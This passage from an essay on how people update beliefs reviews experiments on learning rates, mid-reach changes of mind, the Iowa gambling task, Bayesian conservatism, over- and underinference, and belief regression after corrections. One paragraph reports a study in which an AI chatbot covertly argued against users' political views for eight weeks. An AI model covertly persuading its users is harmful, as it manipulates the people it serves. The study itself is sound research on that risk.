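These experiments also make learning easier than usual, because the experimenters told participants that the source would change from time to time. Bruner and Postman's students got no such warning about trick cards. Without one, people may be wrong about how the source behaves. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* describes evidence that people tend to assume abrupt changes even when nothing is changing, and so overreact to chance runs. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) reviewed older experiments on detecting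 change and found that people only partly account for how noisy and changeable the source is. A big surprise is also not always a reason to learn fast, since it may be an error. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* criticises standard models for assuming a fixed relationship between learning and quantities such as surprise.

The tasks were not designed to show whether people adjusted before they knew why, and moving a slider is itself a way of stating an expectation. But participants never stated how much weight they gave each outcome, and they were probably unaware of some of what set that weight. In another of Nassar's experiments, a manipulation unrelated to the numbers made people's pupils widen, a sign of arousal, and also changed their learning rates. Participants could not have justified that change by pointing to the evidence. The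 title of *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, a study that used the same kind of task, indicates that confidence and behaviour can also diverge.

### Reversing a choice in mid-reach

Some changes of mind take less than a second. In 2009 Resulaj and colleagues asked people to watch a cloud of dots, some drifting left or right together while the others moved at random, and to show which way the group was drifting by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. Sometimes people started towards one target, then swerved and ended at the other. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* explains that because a hand takes time to travel, its path can reveal a change of mind that a button press would hide.

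The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so the swerve could not be a response to later dots. Resulaj and colleagues proposed that the brain was still processing the last dots the person had seen. Signals from the eye take a fraction of a second to reach the brain's decision process, and by then the brain may already have sent the command to move the hand.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a person commits to "left" once the odds in its favour reach 4:1, while three more glimpses are still on their way through the visual system. Each of these glimpses is twice as likely if the dots are moving right as if they are moving left. Together they change the odds to 4:8, or 1:2, so "right" is now the better answer. If the decision process is still running, it can redirect the hand.

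*Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* found that four people using a robotic handle also sometimes reversed their choices. Reversals were rare, and most common when few of the dots moved together, which is also when first choices were most often wrong. On the whole, reversals made people more accurate. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012) tested 14 people with either two or four possible directions. People reversed about as often with four options as with two, and the reversals improved their final answers in both cases. Reversals also occur in tasks without moving dots. In *Movement Improves the Quality of Temporal Perception and Decision-Making*, people judged whether an interval was short or long and could not move until it ended. They reversed on about 3.4 percent of their reaches.

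Evidence still being processed when a person decides cannot explain every change of mind. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found reversals even when people received no additional evidence after their first decision. Most of these reversals followed slow first responses, which suggests a different cause, perhaps a decision that was never quite settled.

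These reversals are good evidence that people can correct a choice very quickly, but weaker evidence that they don't know why they did so. The experimenters recorded hand movements and did not ask for reasons. If asked, a participant who swerved might well have said, "I suddenly thought it was going right." An experiment has to ask people for their reasons to find out whether their choices change before they can explain why. The best-known attempt used a card game.

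### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa designed the game to resemble real decisions, in which gains are obvious and losses are uncertain. A player starts with four face-down decks of cards and chooses one card at a time. Every card wins some play money, but some also carry a loss. The player knows only that the aim is to finish with as much as possible, and the game stops without warning after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* and *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* give the original schedule of wins and losses, which works out like this for the first ten cards of each deck.

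| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

A and B are the bad decks, although they look better at first. The loss in deck B comes on the ninth card, so a player who keeps choosing B wins $800 before losing any money. Healthy players in the Iowa studies gradually moved to C and D.

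In 1997 Bechara and colleagues reported that players made this move before they knew that C and D were better. The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked players to say all they knew about what was going on and how they felt about the game. They used the answers to sort each player's progress into "pre-hunch", "hunch" and "conceptual" periods. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. Players sweated more before choosing from a bad deck than from a good one, apparently even before they could explain what was wrong with the bad deck. This fitted Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily reactions learned from past outcomes steer people's decisions, sometimes without their knowledge.

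Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that the original questions were good enough, because people answering an open question may leave out things they are unsure of or don't think of at the time. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 with much more specific ones. The second group rated each deck, estimated what it would pay on average, and said how much it won, how often it lost and how large its losses were. They also said which deck they would pick if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game.

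The detailed answers made it possible to check whether a player knew enough to justify a preference. For example, if a player said that deck B wins $100 a card and loses once in ten cards, with an average loss of $1,250, those figures imply an average net loss of $25 a card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250), even if the player had not done the calculation.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had paid that player best up to then. They did this because the bad decks pay better early on, so a player who picks them at that stage is responding sensibly to the results so far.

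Measured this way, knowledge did not lag behind behaviour. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most players could identify a better deck, and at every stage they did so more reliably in their answers than in their choices. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. Only two players at some point chose well and said they preferred a good deck without giving figures that supported this on either of the experimenters' two checks. One was playing more or less at random, and the other had described in words what was good or bad about the decks.

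The more detailed questions might have taught the players something, but the two groups performed about equally well overall. With the original questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant 1997 results, in which people chose well in the hunch and conceptual periods. They pointed out that the most important claim was about the period before these two, for which the 1997 results were not statistically significant.

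Maia and McClelland began questioning players after 20 cards, so their experiment reveals little about the choices before then. Players may also have had no figures in mind until someone asked, and could have worked them out then by remembering a few cards from each deck. The researchers accept this, and claim only that players could have based their choices on what they were able to report, not that they did. If the knowledge forms when someone asks, a player who is never asked might move to better decks without noticing that their opinion of any deck had changed.

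### Where the dispute stands

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the 1997 experiment, leaving out the patients and the skin measurements. They also argued that if people know the best strategy more reliably than they follow it, something must come between knowledge and behaviour, and that emotion could be a large part of it. This is a fair point, but it defends only the weaker claim that emotion affects whether people act on what they know. The 1997 paper claimed that emotion guides people before they know the best strategy.

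The skin measurements are also open to doubt. In the original game, the bad decks had the most variable results. When Tomb and colleagues (2002) made the good decks the more variable ones, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks. So the sweating may reflect risk rather than whether a deck is bad. Damasio and colleagues suggested that sweating might signal something bad in one version of the game and something good in the other. Maia and McClelland replied that the body would then need a further signal to tell the two apart, and that nobody had found one.

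Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, filled the gap that Bechara and colleagues had complained about by asking players after every ten cards what they knew and also recording their skin conductance. Players did well, but their skin responses before a choice never distinguished good decks from bad. Most players had partial knowledge of the decks from about the twentieth card. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* summarizes that experiment and reports its own tests in a different game, where the odds changed over time. Those tests also failed to support the hypothesis. The paper does not conclude that the hypothesis is false, since a failed prediction can have other causes.

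It is not even certain that people play well. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the 2004 players' choices and concluded that the prospect of immediate gains had led the players to make short-sighted decisions.

There is therefore little evidence left for the strong claim that people choose the right decks before they can report anything about them. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that people can act sensibly on a partial impression long before they could give a proper explanation. Fernie and Tunney's players chose well while they still understood the game as a whole poorly. The Iowa game is also poorly suited to finding learning without awareness because, as Maia and McClelland note, players can take as long as they like, the outcomes are in plain numbers, and the decks are simple enough to keep track of.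 In other laboratory tasks, people do perform better than their explanations would predict.

People can also know which choice is better and still not make it. In the same game, some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain behind the forehead, kept choosing the bad decks even though they could say which were bad. Rolls and colleagues (1994) had seen something similar in a simpler game, with patients who had damage in the same general area. The patients learned to touch one pattern and avoid another, and when the experimenters reversed the rule, they could report the change but kept touching the old pattern. Fellows and Farah later rearranged the Iowa cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, and patients then played about as well as healthy people. The patients seem to have had trouble giving up a choice that had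 once been rewarded.

### Seeing a change, then taking it back

Randy Gallistel and colleagues asked people to report their expectations continually while a hidden probability changed. *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) explains that in tasks of this type, people watch a long series of draws, for example of coloured balls from a box, and estimate the underlying proportion after each one. The delta rule predicts a small adjustment after every draw. Instead, people leave their estimate alone for many draws and then move it in one step, large or small. Their estimates are still often quite accurate.

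The steps appear even when the hidden probability changes smoothly. In *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, Ricci and Gallistel (2017) varied it in a regular wave. People still held their estimates steady and then changed them in steps, even though they could tell that the probability was rising and falling. They also reported changes quickly and accurately, but sometimes withdrew a change they had already reported.

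It can be rational to take back a report that a proportion has changed. A box that is half green will produce at least seven greens in eight draws about 3.5 percent of the time, and someone who sees such a run may reasonably say that the proportion has gone up. If half of the next 20 draws are green, luck becomes the best explanation of the earlier run. Under the delta rule, later draws cannot change how earlier ones are interpreted, because the rule keeps no record of them. Gallistel's model does keep a record. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study of people judging automated advice, describes both models. In Gallistel's, a person keeps an estimate until recent draws no longer fit it, and only then considers whether the probability has changed or whether the last change they thought they saw was real.

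If Gallistel is right, people keep some trace of what they used to think, at least during an experiment, and each step gives them a chance to notice that their estimate has changed. But the steps may come partly from how people give their answers. Someone whose expectation drifts from 0.50 to 0.53 may not bother to move a marker. Forsgren and colleagues found that accurate, stepwise updating depended on what people knew about the task beforehand and on how they had to respond. In Foucault and Meyniel's experiment, where the slider followed the hand continuously, people adjusted their estimates often. So a sudden jump in someone's stated estimate does not reliably show when their expectation began to change.

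## How far do stated beliefs move when new evidence arrives?

People's choices and running estimates show that they react to evidence. To find out whether they react enough, an experimenter can give them a problem that Bayes' rule solves exactly and ask for a numerical answer. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, quotes a well-known problem of this kind that the psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1968.

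Two bags each hold millions of red and blue poker chips. One bag is 70 percent red and the other is 30 percent red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that they picked the mostly red bag?

Most people say about 70 or 80 percent. The correct answer is 97 percent. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as likely, so one red and one blue cancel out. The four blue chips cancel four of the reds, which leaves four reds:

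odds after the evidence = 1 × (7/3)^4 ≈ 30:1

Someone who answers 70 percent has shifted their estimate exactly as far as a single red chip would warrant. Psychologists use the term conservatism for this tendency to move in the right direction but not far enough.

Benjamin pooled 16 papers on problems of this kind. Two exponents describe how people's answers depart from Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = (odds before it)^d × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)^c

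Bayes' rule sets both c and d to 1. A person with a c below 1 treats the evidence as weaker than it is. Benjamin estimated c at 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. In Edwards's problem, a c of 0.38 gives an answer of 78 percent and a c of 0.20 gives 66 percent, which is roughly what people say.

These exponents summarise people's answers and are not fixed features of the mind. For example, c falls as the sample gets larger. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this with two decks of cards. In one deck, two-thirds of the cards were marked X and one-third O, and in the other the proportions were reversed. They gave different groups samples of different sizes, always with twice as many Xs as Os.

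| Cards drawn | Correct probability of the mostly-X deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 X, 2 O | 80% | 68% |
| 8 X, 4 O | 94% | 70% |
| 40 X, 20 O | 99.9999% | 70% |

People seem to have based their answers on the proportion of Xs, which was the same each time. By Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how many more Xs there are than Os. Two Xs out of two are therefore exactly as strong evidence as 51 out of 100, though they feel much stronger. In other experiments, sample size had some influence, but less than it should.

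Conservatism is much milder with a single draw. Benjamin's average c for one draw was 0.70, or 0.86 when participants were paid. So most of the error in Edwards's problem seems to come from people failing to add up several pieces of evidence, rather than from reluctance to change their beliefs. Participants also had no view to defend, since the two bags were equally likely at the start.

Feedback can correct people's answers without teaching them to judge evidence better. Donnell and DuCharme told people the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and most of the improvement came within the first ten. But when the experimenters set a new problem that untrained people tend to get right, the trained people overreacted, because they had learned only to give more extreme answers.

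### Giving too little weight to the starting point

Benjamin's estimate of d was 0.60, or 0.43 with payment, whereas d would be at least 1 if people simply clung to their starting view. Giving the starting odds too little weight is called base-rate neglect, because in many problems those odds are the rate at which something occurs. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test gives the right result 99 percent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. A positive result then means only a 9 percent chance of disease, because false positives far outnumber true ones. People who neglect the base rate give a much higher figure.

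People can therefore underrate new evidence and still move too far. The dark bakery window should have lowered the woman's credence from 0.90 to 0.69. With a d of 0.60 and a c of 0.70, her odds come to 9^0.60 ÷ 4^0.70 instead of 9 ÷ 4. That is about 1.4:1, a credence of 0.59. She moves too far because she underweights her earlier confidence even more than she underweights the window. This calculation assumes that she treats her own belief as participants treat a base rate an experimenter has just told them, and she may well trust her own belief more.

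The problem grows when evidence arrives one piece at a time, because each new estimate becomes the starting point for the next. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating and real-world beliefs* (2022), Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues showed people beads from one of two boxes, one mostly blue and the other mostly green. People knew whether the split was 90:10, 60:40 or 51:49. Before the first bead and after each of eight beads, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought each box was. The experimenters also paired sequences so that the same beads appeared in opposite orders.

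For a Bayesian, the order would make no difference. But in two online studies, people finished with more confidence in the correct box when most of the evidence for it came late. They also moved further after a bead that contradicted their current view than after one that agreed with it. Both results follow if people shrink their previous log odds by a constant factor before adding each new bead:

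new log odds = ω₁ × old log odds + ω₂ × log odds that the bead alone supports

Ashinoff and colleagues illustrated the model with an ω₁ of 0.88 and, for the 60:40 boxes, an ω₂ of 0.51. Someone with these weights and a credence of 0.73 would move to 0.75 after a bead that supported their belief and to 0.66 after one that counted against it. Under Bayes' rule, they would move to 0.80 or 0.64. After eight beads, the first would count 41 percent as much as the eighth. However many blue beads this person saw from a 60:40 box, their credence that the box is mostly blue would never exceed 0.85.

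Discounting old evidence makes sense when the source might change, as with the learning rates that rise after a jump. But these boxes stayed the same throughout each sequence, and the beads already drawn stayed on the screen, so people did not have to remember them. Ashinoff and colleagues think people have only a noisy sense of the credence they have built up, so they sensibly rely on it less. In support, they found that people whose answers varied more also showed more base-rate neglect. People with more base-rate neglect were also more likely to hold unusual beliefs outside the experiment, although this is only a correlation.

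Shu and Wu found that people ended up with different degrees of belief depending on whether they saw the same ten signals one, two or five at a time. So a person who gets a month's evidence in a single afternoon may reach a different conclusion from someone who gets it piece by piece, even if both try equally hard to be accurate.

Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) used a different method, inferring people's beliefs from their choices, and found nearly the opposite response to contrary evidence. Their participants acted as if they had missed 28 percent of the signals and misread 19 percent of those that contradicted their priors. Such misreading would make beliefs move less after contrary signals, whereas in the beads task they moved more. Someone could have both biases, discounting an old credence and also sometimes mistaking a contrary signal for a supporting one. Experimenters would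 have to measure both in the same people to know which usually has the larger effect.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

For decades, researchers usually concluded that people underreact to new evidence. Benjamin called underreaction "by far the dominant direction of bias" in bag-and-chip experiments. The papers Benjamin surveyed include some 500 sets of problems with two bags whose proportions mirror each other. But when people in these problems saw a single draw, it pointed to the right bag at least 60 percent of the time, which is stronger evidence than most of what people meet in daily life.

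In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) had 500 people guess which of two decks a card had come from. The weakest cards pointed to the right deck 50.5 percent of the time, and the strongest did so 95.3 percent of the time. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as they were.

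The strength of a piece of evidence, S, is its size in log odds. The formula that fitted people's answers was

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

This gives the following average answers when both decks start out equally likely.

| How often such a card points to the right deck | Correct credence | Credence from the formula | Perceived strength ÷ true strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
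| 55% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 64% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

Overreacting to one weak card produces an error of only one percentage point, but it matters when weak evidence keeps coming. Someone who sees twenty independent 51-percent cards that all point the same way, and reacts to each as the formula predicts, would reach 0.82 instead of 0.69. If the cards pointed in different directions, the person's belief would swing back and forth for little reason.

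Card problems feel like a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. They compared the answers with an independent estimate based on data. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence about who will win, and a fourth-quarter basket is strong evidence. Fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones, with the change coming in the third quarter.

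The team then looked at prices in betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct credence but a property of Bayes' rule still allows a check. A person who changes a credence should, on average, be learning something, so the average squared change should match the average drop in uncertainty. In the bakery example, when the woman's credence is 0.90, her uncertainty is 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.090. After she sees whether the window is dark or lit, her uncertainty will average 0.075, a drop of 0.015. The average squared change in her credence is also 0.015. If her average squared change over many mornings were larger than this, an observer could tell that she was overreacting without knowing whether the bakery was ever open.

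Prices in sports betting, and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index, moved too much when the outcome was far off and news about it was weak. They moved too little or about the right amount when the outcome was near. This happened even though a lot of money was at stake. Market prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, though, and the time left until the outcome is only a rough measure of how strong the news is.

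### What could produce both patterns

Careless answers could look like both overreaction and underreaction. Nearly everyone in the card experiment knew which way to move, so someone who should say 0.52 would hardly ever go below 0.50. Suppose answers would otherwise be split evenly among 0.42, 0.52 and 0.62, but the lowest group says 0.50 instead. The average is then 0.55, which looks like overreaction. If the correct answer is 0.95 and answers would otherwise be split evenly among 0.85, 0.95 and 1.05, the highest group has to say 1.00. The average is then 0.93, which looks like underreaction. The median is correct in both cases, so it would show no bias. Augenblick and colleagues report that the whole spread of answers was centred where their theory predicts, so careless answers are probably not the main cause of the overreaction and underreaction.

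Enke and Graeber proposed that people stay closer to their prior when they are unsure how to use the evidence. This explains underreaction, but not why someone who starts at 0.50 moves too far after seeing a nearly useless card. A pull towards the middle of the scale cannot explain this either, because the middle is also 0.50. To separate the two ideas, an experimenter has to start some people at other probabilities. Augenblick and colleagues did this in a follow-up with 500 new participants, who started at 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2. People still overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. Overall, they gave their priors nearly full weight (0.98, where 1 is correct), and neglected them significantly only when the card was strong.

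Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they adjust their estimate of its strength towards a typical value. A person who knew only the direction would move their belief by the same middling amount every time, which would be too much for weak evidence and too little for strong. If they were unsure of the direction as well, the sensible default would be not to move, and they would generally underreact.

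The theory predicts that people with rougher estimates will show the pattern more strongly. Augenblick and colleagues found that it was stronger among people whose reactions varied more from one problem to the next, in the early rounds of the experiment, and among people who did worse on a short test of whether they check their first intuition. People who said they were unsure of their answers also tended to show it more, but that link was weaker and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

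Another possible explanation is that people misread any probability near one-half. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested this with decks that did not mirror each other, such as one that was almost evenly split and another that was 82 percent diamonds. If this explanation were right, the almost evenly split deck should have distorted people's answers even when the card was informative. It had no consistent effect, which suggests that people misjudge the evidence rather than the probabilities.

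Rough perception is harder to tell apart from limited attention. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) combine the two in a model where people first simplify the problem and then process the simplified version imprecisely. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) point out that the strength of evidence usually depends on several features, such as the number of draws and the make-up of the bags. In their model, people adjust only partly for each feature, depending on how much attention they give it. Neglecting one feature produces the familiar pattern of too much movement after weak evidence and too little after strong. Neglecting several can make people too sensitive to one of the others, so that they overreact to weak and strong evidence alike, which a rough sense of overall strength would not predict. The best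 way to separate the accounts is therefore to vary several features of the evidence independently. Bastianello and Imas report experiments that support their model.

How far people's beliefs move also depends on the question they have to answer. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) gave people the same information and asked them either to infer something from it or to revise a forecast. People underreacted when they inferred, but not in the same way when they forecast. So someone's reaction to news may depend on whether they ask what it shows or what will happen next.

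Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) measured many biases in a single experiment by asking people for whole distributions of belief instead of single numbers. The most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, the expectation that a streak will continue. Most of the biases averaged out across the group, and overreaction looked less common once the model allowed for other distortions. Someone who expects streaks to continue would overreact to a run of similar results even without misjudging the strength of the evidence.

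Augenblick and colleagues' account therefore fits best where a single clue has an obvious direction, like a basket or a card, but it explains only part of Edwards's problem. In their experiment, people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, and the shortfall was about the same for weak and strong cards. So a person may misjudge how strong each clue is and, separately, fail to add the clues up.

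### Whether the change lasts

All of these experiments asked for a credence within moments of showing the evidence, but a change of belief may fade. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues followed 612 people for a month. Participants rated 16 false claims, such as that the mercury in vaccines can cause harm, and 16 true ones from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Then 410 of them read a short explanation, with a reputable source, of why each claim was false or true. The rest read no explanations. Everyone rated the claims again immediately and a month later, and those who had read the explanations also said whether they had been told that each claim was true or false.

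The corrections worked very well at first. Immediately afterwards, people believed only 11.7 percent of the false claims, meaning that they rated them 6 or higher. A month later they believed 27.4 percent. Psychologists call this return towards an earlier belief belief regression. The researchers measured it as a fraction of the original change:

regression = (rating after a month − rating right after the correction) ÷ (rating before the correction − rating right after it)

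Someone who went from 6 to 2 and then back to 4 would score 0.5. About 78 percent of people scored between 0 and 1, so they kept only part of the change. About 10 percent ended up believing the claims more than they had at the start, and 12 percent believed them less after a month than right after the correction.

People who came to believe a false claim again after it was corrected might have remembered the correction but stopped accepting it, or they might have forgotten it. They rarely believed a claim while correctly remembering that they had been told it was false, and this did not become more common, going from 7.0 percent of cases right after the correction to 6.2 percent a month later. Cases in which they believed a claim and misremembered being told it was true rose from 4.1 percent to 15.6 percent over that month. By then, these made up 57 percent of the cases in which people still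 believed a false claim.

After allowing for measurement error, memory for the corrections accounted for 66 percent of the variation in how much people's beliefs regressed. This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way. Someone who has forgotten the explanation and now thinks the claim is probably true may guess that they were told so. The order of the memory and belief questions made no difference, but that doesn't rule out such guesses. Either way, a revision becomes harder to notice, because these people now remember the experimenters as having agreed with them.

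The experiment may understate how much people forget in ordinary life. Each correction showed people their own earlier rating and asked how surprised they were, which made them read with some care. People who were more surprised regressed slightly less, but the correlation was weak (−0.11). The claims were also not very emotional, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for committed conspiracy theorists or for beliefs central to someone's worldview.

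### Gradual and open persuasion

Under conservatism, many small pushes might move an opinion further than one big one. A field experiment tested something close to this, although there is no correct credence to compare policy opinions with. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an AI chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

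The eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, which Velez and colleagues constructed afterwards, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Many people in the covert group received hardly any evidence, so this does not show that people ignore small pieces of it. Four in ten never saw the argument. When the chatbot raised the subject, it typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never saw the argument only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068, so brief mentions do seem to persuade less than a sustained case. People who got more of these brief mentions were no more persuaded.

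The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, which is also when corrections have their largest effect. They did check how long a similar effect lasted on a different topic. Earlier in the study, they paid people to talk with a chatbot that presented social media favourably, and this moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

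## Why are anomalies so often explained away at once?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a mistake he had made years earlier in an internet chatroom. Someone asked for advice on behalf of a friend who had sudden chest pains. The friend had called an ambulance, but the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse.

The story puzzled Yudkowsky. He had read that ambulance crews in New York had to take every caller to the emergency room, even people who only wanted somewhere warm to go, because the company could otherwise face a costly lawsuit, so a crew should not have left a man with chest pains at home. But he also remembered that his own doctor had sometimes stayed calm about alarming symptoms and had always been right. So he told the chatroom that if the paramedics thought it was nothing, it must be nothing. The person later said that the friend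 had made up the story.

Yudkowsky could have doubted what he had read about ambulance crews, the paramedics' judgement or the story itself. He made an exception to the rule about ambulance crews and kept believing the story, which was false. His explanation felt slightly forced, but he ignored the feeling. He concluded that someone who can explain every outcome equally well knows nothing. He also suggested that people believe what they hear by default and disbelieve it only with effort, citing a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. At least two replications have cast doubt on that result, so default belief is probably not the main explanation.

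In Edwards's poker chip problem, the mix of chips in each bag determines what a drawn chip means, so people can go wrong only in judging how strongly it counts as evidence. In ordinary life, people also have to interpret what they observe, and they can often find an interpretation that leaves their beliefs unchanged.

### Eight ways to respond

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, sorted people's responses to contrary evidence into seven kinds, using examples from the history of science and from classrooms. When they tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), it mostly held up, but they had to add an eighth kind, saying that one is unsure whether the evidence is sound. The woman walking to the bakery could respond to the dark window in any of these ways.

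| Response | What she might think |
|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Nothing. She walks on. |
| Reject it | "The sun is in my eyes. That window isn't really dark." |
| Profess uncertainty about it | "I can't tell from here whether it's dark." |
| Exclude it as irrelevant | "Lights have nothing to do with opening hours." |
| Hold it in abeyance | "That's odd. I'll find out why some other time." |
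| Reinterpret it | "The baker is working at the back." |
| Accept it and change a side belief | "They must have started saving electricity." |
| Accept it and change the main belief | "It's closed." |

Scientists do these things too. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium in rock from the end of the Cretaceous period, and argued that a meteor or comet had caused the mass extinction at that time. At a later conference on mass extinctions, which Alvarez attended, the palaeontologists did not mention iridium.

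Students often reject evidence that they are wrong. Many believe that a light bulb uses up some of the current passing through it. One teacher put a meter on each side of a bulb to show students that the current was the same, and many of them said the equipment was broken. In another study, chemistry undergraduates got correct results that contradicted their beliefs, and 45 percent of them said the results were wrong. Nearly half of those who said so could not point to a specific error.

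Seven of the eight responses leave the main belief in place, but the list does not show how often people choose each response or how often that choice is justified. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great new discovery would be right 95 percent of the time. They remark that, by that standard, science students may be remarkably open to new data.

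The responses also differ in whether a person could later report the conflict. Someone who rejects a reading because they think the meter is broken knows that it conflicted with their belief, whereas someone who reinterprets the evidence may not. If they believe a bakery is open and suppose that the baker is working at the back, a dark window is what they would expect to see.

### Scientists at work

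In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists often could not remember the steps they had taken to develop an idea, so he relied mainly on recordings of their weekly meetings.

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein et al., 2004) analysed 12 meetings from three laboratories. Of the 417 results that came up, 223 were not what the scientists had predicted. The scientists blamed the method for 196 of these, suggesting for example that someone had used the wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27, or 12 percent. Interviews suggested that they usually blamed the method because they knew how often experiments go wrong.

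The scientists then followed up 154 of the unexpected results and got the same result in 84 cases. They now gave theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84, or 61 percent. The surprise apparently did not recur in the other 70, which suggests that they had often been right to blame the method.

In a companion experiment, 32 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a red pill made patients happy. The experimenters first described a biological mechanism by which the pill could work, gave a reason to think it could not, or said something neutral. Strong data raised ratings by 2.03 points compared with weak data when the mechanism was plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it was not. The gap between these two effects was no longer statistically significant once people had seen data on 40 patients. With so few participants, some gap may have remained, but the result fits what the biologists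 did.

People working alone or in pairs may behave differently from a group that can argue. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers studying a galaxy together and a physicist studying a computer simulation alone, all using their own data. While the same image was on the screen, the astronomers referred back to each anomaly 7.4 times on average and to each expected feature 1.7 times. For the physicist, the figures were 5.0 and 1.2. The scientists proposed explanations for most anomalies within the next ten remarks, but seldom did so for expected features.

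The scientists did not always stop at a quick explanation. The astronomers found a large cloud of gas where no stars were forming. After several attempts to explain it, one said they couldn't ignore it, and the other agreed but added, "Gloss over it." They moved on but kept coming back to the cloud, and produced four more hypotheses. The physicist thought he had explained an odd growth pattern and said he was pretty much done. Then he interrupted himself and admitted that he did not understand it.

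These studies are good evidence that scientists do not simply dismiss the anomalies they notice. They are weaker evidence about other people, since finding anomalies is part of a scientist's job. Trickett and colleagues also watched only three people for little more than an hour, and could count only the anomalies those people mentioned.

### Which belief to give up

Soon after astronomers recognised Uranus as a planet in 1781, they found that it did not follow the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Rather than give up the theory, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated in 1845 that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the irregularities. A year later astronomers found the planet, Neptune, with a telescope.

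The prediction about Uranus had depended on Newton's theory and on the assumption that astronomers knew of every body that pulled on Uranus noticeably. Philosophers call such an assumption an auxiliary hypothesis, and a person can change it to save a main belief. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the beliefs behind it is wrong, but not which one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this argument to all beliefs, including everyday ones about geography.

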